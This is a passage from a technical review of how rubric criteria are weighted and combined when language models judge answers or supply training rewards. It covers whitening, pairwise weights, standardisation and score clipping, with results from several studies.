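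Comparing criteria in pairs does not guarantee better weights. MAPLE, an earlier method, also has models do this, but it fits the weights with a Bradley–Terry model and doesn't check for contradictions. It averaged about 74.0% on the six benchmarks, compared with 74.5% for simple labels. Revising contradictory judgments helped Yang and colleagues' method most on Chat-Hard, where it raised accuracy from 80.4%, slightly below equal weights, to 81.8%.

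Some of these benchmarks don't directly measure agreement with people. RubricBench and ResearchQA have human preference labels, but JudgeBench's labels reflect which answer is factually and logically correct. The gain was largest on Precise-IF, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions, possibly because the model is prompted to rank explicit instructions above general quality when it compares criteria.

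### Training chatbots on the weighted scores

Yang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train three small language models on real users' prompts. The table shows how often the trained models beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length. The fourth column shows the results when the weights correct for overlapping criteria.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Overlap correction | Pairwise comparisons |
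|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 16.7% | 19.1% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% | 37.7% |

The pairwise weights also beat equal weights by 2.0 to 3.3 points on BiGGen Bench, which tests a range of abilities, and by 1.0 to 2.9 points on Arena-Hard after correcting for style. These results suggest that a small improvement in accuracy can matter more in training, where a model can learn to exploit the same scoring error repeatedly.

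However, GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final answers, so the trained models may partly have learned to meet the criteria GPT-4.1 weights heavily, which may not be the ones people care about most. Gunjal and colleagues found no benefit from importance labels in training, but they used different prompts, criteria and tests, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Lower weights for overlap and uncertainty

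An important criterion can still deserve less weight, for example because another criterion covers the same thing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of criteria whose verdicts tend to agree. The method estimates these correlations from sample answers, so it needs no preference labels. It then transforms the verdicts into uncorrelated scores with equal variances (*whitening*) and weights those scores equally.

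Whitening gives the original criteria weights proportional to Σ^(−1/2) times a column of ones, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the verdicts. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with equal variances, two with a correlation of 0.8 and a third uncorrelated with both. Their weights are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, so the overlapping pair gets 60% of the total, compared with 67% under equal weights. As the correlation approaches 1, the pair's share falls only to about 59%. One criterion could then replace both, so the pair should get 50%, and whitening corrects less than half of the double counting in this example.

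Shen and colleagues compared whitening with equal weights and with weights that a model assigned, using the same criteria each time.

| Judge and benchmark | Equal | Assigned by a model | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, human votes | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1, human votes | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

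The human votes, which cover about 10,200 pairs of answers on Chatbot Arena, are better evidence about agreement with people than the JudgeBench test, which has only 350 pairs. On these votes, whitening beat equal weights by 2.5 to 2.7 points, and the model's importance weights alone gave more than half of that gain.

Whitening helped most when the rubrics were likely to overlap. Shen and colleagues' program proposes new criteria until it has rejected a set number of them as redundant or misleading. Raising that number from 15 to 20 lowered accuracy with equal weights from 70.0% to 66.3%, but accuracy with whitening stayed almost the same, at 73.1%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, whitening also beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

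Another reason to lower a criterion's weight is that the verifier may be unsure about it. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask the verifier about each criterion in six wordings and use the majority verdict. They set the weight by comparing the disagreement among the six verdicts with the verifier's record on about 2,000 criteria with known answers. If the verdicts were unanimous and right on 80% of those criteria, a new criterion with unanimous verdicts gets a raw weight of 1, but one with a single dissenting verdict gets about 0.2.

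These weights contain no information about importance, yet they beat equal weights by 1.5 to 2.8 points on RubricBench and by 5.0 to 8.3 points on ResearchQA, depending on the verifier. Some of this gain comes from taking a majority of six verdicts, which with equal weights added 1.2 to 2.4 points on ResearchQA and almost nothing on RubricBench.

Importance weights may work partly because minor criteria are harder to judge, so lowering their weight removes some noise as well as reflecting what people care about. In *Autorubric*, two AI judges agreed less on "nice-to-have" criteria (kappa 0.477) than on supporting ones (0.566) or core ones (0.532). This difference is modest, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Testing importance weights on verdicts that people had checked would help separate the two effects.

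### A study that found no consistent gain

Qian and colleagues examined three stages of rubric scoring: organising the criteria, judging them and combining the verdicts. To study the last stage, they changed only the aggregation rule and kept the criteria and verdicts fixed. Their simplest rule used a flat list of criteria with importance scores from 1 to 5 assigned by a model. They compared this with hierarchical aggregation, which groups related criteria into branches and combines the scores branch by branch. They also applied whitening to both.

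| Rule | DeepSeek V4 Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list with importance scores | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Hierarchy | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat list with whitening | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchy with whitening | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Neither hierarchy nor whitening helped consistently. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than the choice of aggregation rule, which adds little once the criteria and verdicts are fixed.

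As in the web application benchmark, grouping criteria also changes their weights. A hierarchy can reduce double counting within a branch, but it can give a minor criterion too much influence because it has a branch to itself.

These results do not contradict the gains over equal weights, because Qian and colleagues never tested equal weights. Their flat list already used the kind of importance scores that beat equal weights in Shen and colleagues' experiments, so they could have found only the additional gain from whitening, which was 0.9 to 1.3 points in those experiments.

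A gain that small would be hard to detect. Qian and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 750 pairs. If two rules gave different verdicts on a tenth of those pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.2 points. Most of the differences in the table are about that size or smaller, so the results don't rule out a one-point gain from whitening.

The criteria in Qian and colleagues' data may also have overlapped less, leaving less for whitening to correct. The data came from HealthBench and RubricBench, where experts had written separate criteria for distinct requirements. Shen and colleagues used a program that generated about 20 criteria per prompt, which leaves more room for overlap. Yang and colleagues found that whitening gained only 0.9 points over equal weights on RubricBench, its smallest gain, and 1.0 each on Chat-Hard and JudgeBench,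 its next smallest.

Strong evidence suggests that the criteria matter more than the weights. When Pan, Yang and colleagues replaced RubricBench's human-checked criteria with ones written by a model, accuracy with equal weights fell by about 25 to 28 points. Their uncertainty weights recovered only 1.1 to 1.4 of those points. Good weights can't make up for a missing criterion, or for one that rewards the wrong thing. Still, Qian and colleagues kept importance scores from 1 to 5 in the complete rubric method they built from their findings.

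An experiment could settle most of the remaining disagreement by comparing equal weights, scores from 1 to 5, pairwise weights and whitening on the same verdicts. It would need to use both expert-written and generated criteria, and to choose settings on separate data. It should also report accuracy separately for pairs where each answer wins at least one criterion, because positive weights can change the winner only in those pairs. Including HealthBench-style points would show whether physicians' weights predict people's preferences better than a model's do, which none of these comparisons tested.

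## When equal weights do not have equal effects

A criterion's influence on a ranking depends on both its weight and how much its scores differ between items. If all items score the same on a criterion, it can't change the order, while a criterion with widely spread scores can determine almost the entire ranking. Equal weights therefore rarely give equal influence, and importance weights on rubric criteria rarely match the criteria's actual influence. Rescaling the scores can even out the influence, but it can also magnify noise.

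### Three answers before and after standardising

Suppose a reader rates three answers from 0 to 10 on correctness and tone, and the ratings have standard deviations of 0.82 for correctness and 3.27 for tone. Standardising the ratings, as Dawes did, gives both dimensions the same mean and spread.

| Answer | Correctness | Tone | Plain total | Standardised correctness | Standardised tone | Standardised total |
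|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 15 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| C | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

The plain total ranks the answers in the same order as tone does and puts the least correct one first. After standardising, B ranks first. The tone scores are four times as spread out as the correctness scores, so standardising produces the same ranking as giving correctness four times the weight of tone. With those weights, the totals would be 33, 37 and 29.

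The plain total is the better choice if a point is worth the same on both scales and the answers really do differ more in tone. Standardising assumes instead that a typical gap in correctness matters as much as a typical gap in tone. It also makes the order of two answers depend on the ratings of the other answers. For example, adding a fourth answer with 1 for correctness and 5 for tone more than triples the spread of correctness and moves A back ahead of B, although their own ratings have not changed.

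### Nominal and effective weights

The number in the formula is the *nominal weight*. In 1968 the psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced the *effective weight*, which divides the variance of the total S among the dimensions:

effective weight of dimension i = covariance(wᵢxᵢ, S) / variance(S)

Effective weights add up to 100%. In the example, tone has an effective weight of 108% and correctness has −8%. The weight for correctness is negative because the more correct answers tended to have lower totals. After standardising, each has an effective weight of 50%.

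Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, point out that a negative share of the variance makes little sense. They measure influence by the squared correlation between a dimension and the total, or by a similar measure that allows for curved relationships. No measure is perfect, because a dimension's own contribution is unambiguously defined only if the dimensions are uncorrelated, as Carlson (2014) shows in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*.

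In Paruolo and colleagues' main example, a university dean averages each lecturer's scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have variances of 1, publications supply seven ninths of the variance of the average. Standardising the scores fixes this by giving them equal variances. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, what they share is still counted twice, and the standardised average has a squared correlation of 0.66 with each of them and only 0.23 with publications. The effective weights are closer together, at 39%, 39% and 23%, but still unequal.

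In published rankings, an indicator's nominal weight can also differ from its measured influence. In a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20% but only 9% of the measured influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, four indicators with weights from 11% to 33% had almost equal influence because they were strongly correlated, and Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic".

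They also calculated which weights would give every indicator its intended influence. In four of the five indices they tried, some weights would have to be negative, so a better score on those indicators would lower the total. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, use a numerical search to find weights that bring each dimension's influence close to what was intended. They also separate the influence a dimension has on its own from the part due to its correlation with others. If nearly all of a dimension's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight may have very little effect.

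Equal influence is not always desirable. Going by the published figures for HelpSteer2, helpfulness has an effective weight of 71% in a plain sum of helpfulness and coherence, and coherence has 29%. Standardising both scores would make their effective weights equal, which would increase the influence of coherence, the noisier score.

### Standardising rewards during training

Differences in scale also matter when developers train a model on several rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives an example of three rewards where the one with the widest scale accounts for 91% of the variance of the total.

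Group relative policy optimization, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average, normally adds up the rewards, then divides by the spread of the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that when a group has two answers and one earns neither of two yes/no rewards, the other gets the same reinforcement whether it earns one reward or both. Their method standardises each reward before adding, so earning both counts twice as much as earning one. It did better than adding first in tests on tool use, mathematics and code.

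Standardising first can also break cancellation ties. Suppose that of four answers, two meet only the first criterion, one meets only the second and one meets neither. Three answers have the same plain total, but after standardising, the answer that meets the second criterion gets the highest score, because that criterion varies less within the group. This tie-break depends on the group, not on how important each criterion is. Standardising doesn't always break these ties. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. The standardised rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still cancel.

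Weights on standardised rewards don't always have the intended effect. Liu and colleagues found that if one goal is much easier than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. Giving the easy reward only once the harder one had reached a threshold worked better. This approach resembles a lexicographic rule.

Correlated rewards still count extra after standardising. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by whitening, the method that Shen and colleagues used on rubrics. But if the nominal weights are unequal and the correlation is high, whitening can give the reward with the smaller weight a negative weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens at any correlation above 0.55. In a mathematics experiment where the correlation reached about 0.98, the average reward for correct formatting fell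 from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

### When a judge is surer about some criteria than others

Yes/no criteria can also have unequal effects if the judge gives a continuous score instead of a yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, from November 2026, uses the judge's log probability of "Yes" minus its log probability of "No". A positive score means the judge rates the answer as meeting the criterion, and a larger one means more confidence.

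The researchers define a criterion's *gain* on a question, Δₖ, as its average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. With the small language model Mistral-7B as judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above average therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below, even though their weights are equal.

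To see how this affects a ranking, write each score as

score = aₖ + ΔₖYₖ + εₖ

where aₖ is the average score of answers that fail criterion k, Yₖ is 1 if this answer meets it and 0 if not, and εₖ is whatever remains. Now subtract the average score of answer Q from that of answer P. The aₖ terms cancel. If Δ̄ is the average gain over all K criteria, each Δₖ equals Δ̄ plus its deviation from Δ̄, and the difference splits into three parts:

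R(P) − R(Q) = B + G + E

B = Δ̄ × (criteria P meets − criteria Q meets) / K

G = Σ (Δₖ − Δ̄) × (Yₖ(P) − Yₖ(Q)) / K

E = Σ (εₖ(P) − εₖ(Q)) / K

B is the *base signal*, the difference that would remain if all gains were equal and there were no noise. G is the effect of the imbalance, and E is the residual. In this invented example, P meets the last two criteria and Q meets only the first.

| Answer | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Average |
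|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Q | 24 | −6 | −6 | 4 |

The gains are 30, 12 and 12, and their average is 18. P meets one more criterion than Q, so B is 18/3 = 6. G is (−12 − 6 − 6)/3 = −8, and E is zero. The sum is 6 − 8 + 0 = −2, so Q scores 2 points higher than P, because the judge is very sure about the one criterion Q meets.

The researchers tested this on PointRubric, a dataset introduced in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its training split has 417 questions, each with four answers and six criteria. GPT-4o supplied the verdicts treated as true, and humans who checked 100 other answers from the dataset agreed with 90.9% of its verdicts, after weighting. Mistral-7B's scores ordered the pair correctly 99.0% of the time when G favoured the answer that met more criteria, and 86.4% of the time when G favoured the other answer.

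The formula does not fully separate imbalance from noise, because the researchers estimate each gain from only four answers. If only one of those answers meets a criterion, any error in its score becomes part of the gain and its residual is zero.

### What yes/no verdicts lose

Reducing each score to yes or no removes the differences in confidence, but it made the rankings much less accurate. The table shows the share of questions for which each method put all the answers in the right order. RubricHub-6 has six answers per question and 16 criteria, and a model gives the verdicts. Qwen3.6-27B is a larger and more accurate judge.

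| Scores added up | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw continuous scores | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Yes/no verdicts | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Probabilities of "Yes" | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Raw scores, gains equalised | 70.3% | 12.4% | 79.1% | 21.9% |
| Clipped scores | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

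Ties explain most of the drop from 75.3% to 31.4%. Six yes/no verdicts allow only seven totals. If one answer should beat another, a tie between them counts as a failure, and the whole question is marked wrong after a single such tie.

Comparing yes/no totals with summed probabilities helps show how common these ties were. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, 94% of the probabilities were below 0.02 or above 0.98, so adding them is almost the same as counting yes verdicts. Yet the summed probabilities ranked 74.6% of questions correctly, because small differences in confidence broke the ties. Yes/no totals failed on about 565 of 2,182 pairs and summed probabilities on about 143. The probabilities never corrected a pair that the verdicts had put in the wrong order, so at least 422 of the 565 failures, or 75%, were ties.

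The measure exaggerates the practical disadvantage of yes/no totals. With half credit for ties, they would get 84–87% of the pairs right, compared with 93.5% for raw scores. The measure also ignores the 320 pairs in which both answers meet the same number of criteria, so a continuous score is not penalised for putting one far above the other. As in translation, a good rule should recognise real ties.

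### Why equalising the gains made the ranking worse

To test whether equalising the gains would improve the ranking, the researchers used the true verdicts to subtract aₖ from each score and divide by Δₖ, which makes every gain equal to 1. The share of PointRubric questions ranked correctly with Mistral-7B fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

Dividing by a small gain magnifies noise. Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20, another has a gain of 2, and the scores on both have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. One answer meets only the first criterion and the other meets neither. With raw scores, the better answer leads by 20 points on average, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 6, and the worse answer scores higher less than 0.1% of the time. After each score is divided by its criterion's gain, the average lead is 1 and the standard deviation of the noise is 2.1, so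 the worse answer scores higher 32% of the time. Nearly all of that noise comes from the second criterion, which the judge could hardly assess and which had less influence before the division.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes a similar problem in chatbot training. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their spread gives a prompt whose rewards are mostly noise as much influence as any other. Removing this step improved both the quality and variety of the answers.

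Part of the drop may also come from how the researchers handled missing gains. A criterion has no gain when all the answers to a question have the same true verdict on it, and the researchers left the scores for such criteria unchanged. At least one criterion was affected in 114 of the 417 PointRubric questions. A typical raw gain is about 22, while the equalised gains are 1, so random variation on an unchanged criterion could easily outweigh the other criteria. On RubricHub-6, 79% of questions had such a criterion, and equalising lowered Qwen3.6-27B's result from 37.0% to 21.9%. This mismatch should affect probabilities less, because they always stay between 0 and 1. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the result for probabilities fell by only 2.9 points.

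### Limiting extreme scores

The researchers' method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits how much any one score can contribute and doesn't require true verdicts. It sorts all the scores for a question, 24 in PointRubric, and splits them into a low and a high group so that the total distance between the scores and their group's median is as small as possible. The two medians become the limits. The method moves any score outside them to the nearest limit and leaves the rest unchanged.

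In the example with P and Q, the low group is three scores of −6 and the high group is 6, 6 and 24, so the limits are −6 and 6. Q's 24 becomes 6, which lowers Q's average to −2, so P now has the higher average, at 2.

Clipping gave the best result in every column of the table, but some of the gains are tiny. On PointRubric, it ranked eight more questions correctly than raw scores did with Mistral-7B as the judge, and two more with Qwen3.6-27B. The clearest gain was on RubricHub-6 with Qwen3.6-27B, where it ranked 29 more of 565 questions correctly. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit. Across both datasets and both judges, clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 sets of answers correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping on both sides.

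The difference was larger in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, three times per method. The average score on WritingBench, a writing test that another model grades from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw scores, to 48.5 with probabilities and to 52.2 with clipping. They did not train a model on yes/no totals.

### The right order assumes equal importance

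In these ranking tests, the correct order ranks answers by how many criteria they meet. The study therefore assumes that the criteria matter equally and measures how well a judge's scores reproduce that order. It can't show whether people would prefer the answers that meet more criteria.

Another test used PointRubric's official weights to define the right order, with 3 for hard requirements and 1 for softer qualities. Applying those same weights to the raw scores didn't improve results on 521 new questions. Mistral-7B stayed at 75.8%, and Qwen3.6-27B fell from 81.6% to 80.8%. A criterion's influence depends on its weight times its gain, so weights of 3 and 1 need not make one criterion three times as influential as another. With equal weights, clipping the scores did better than leaving them raw for Mistral-7B (80.2%) but slightly worse for Qwen3.6-27B (81.0%).

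An imbalance in the gains can also match people's priorities by accident. If criterion 1 in the example is correctness and the other two are tone and format, most readers would want Q, which beats P on the raw scores but loses to it after clipping with equal weights. A developer who clips the scores and then gives correctness a weight of 3 also gets Q, with a weighted average of 1.2 against −1.2 for P, but has chosen that priority deliberately.
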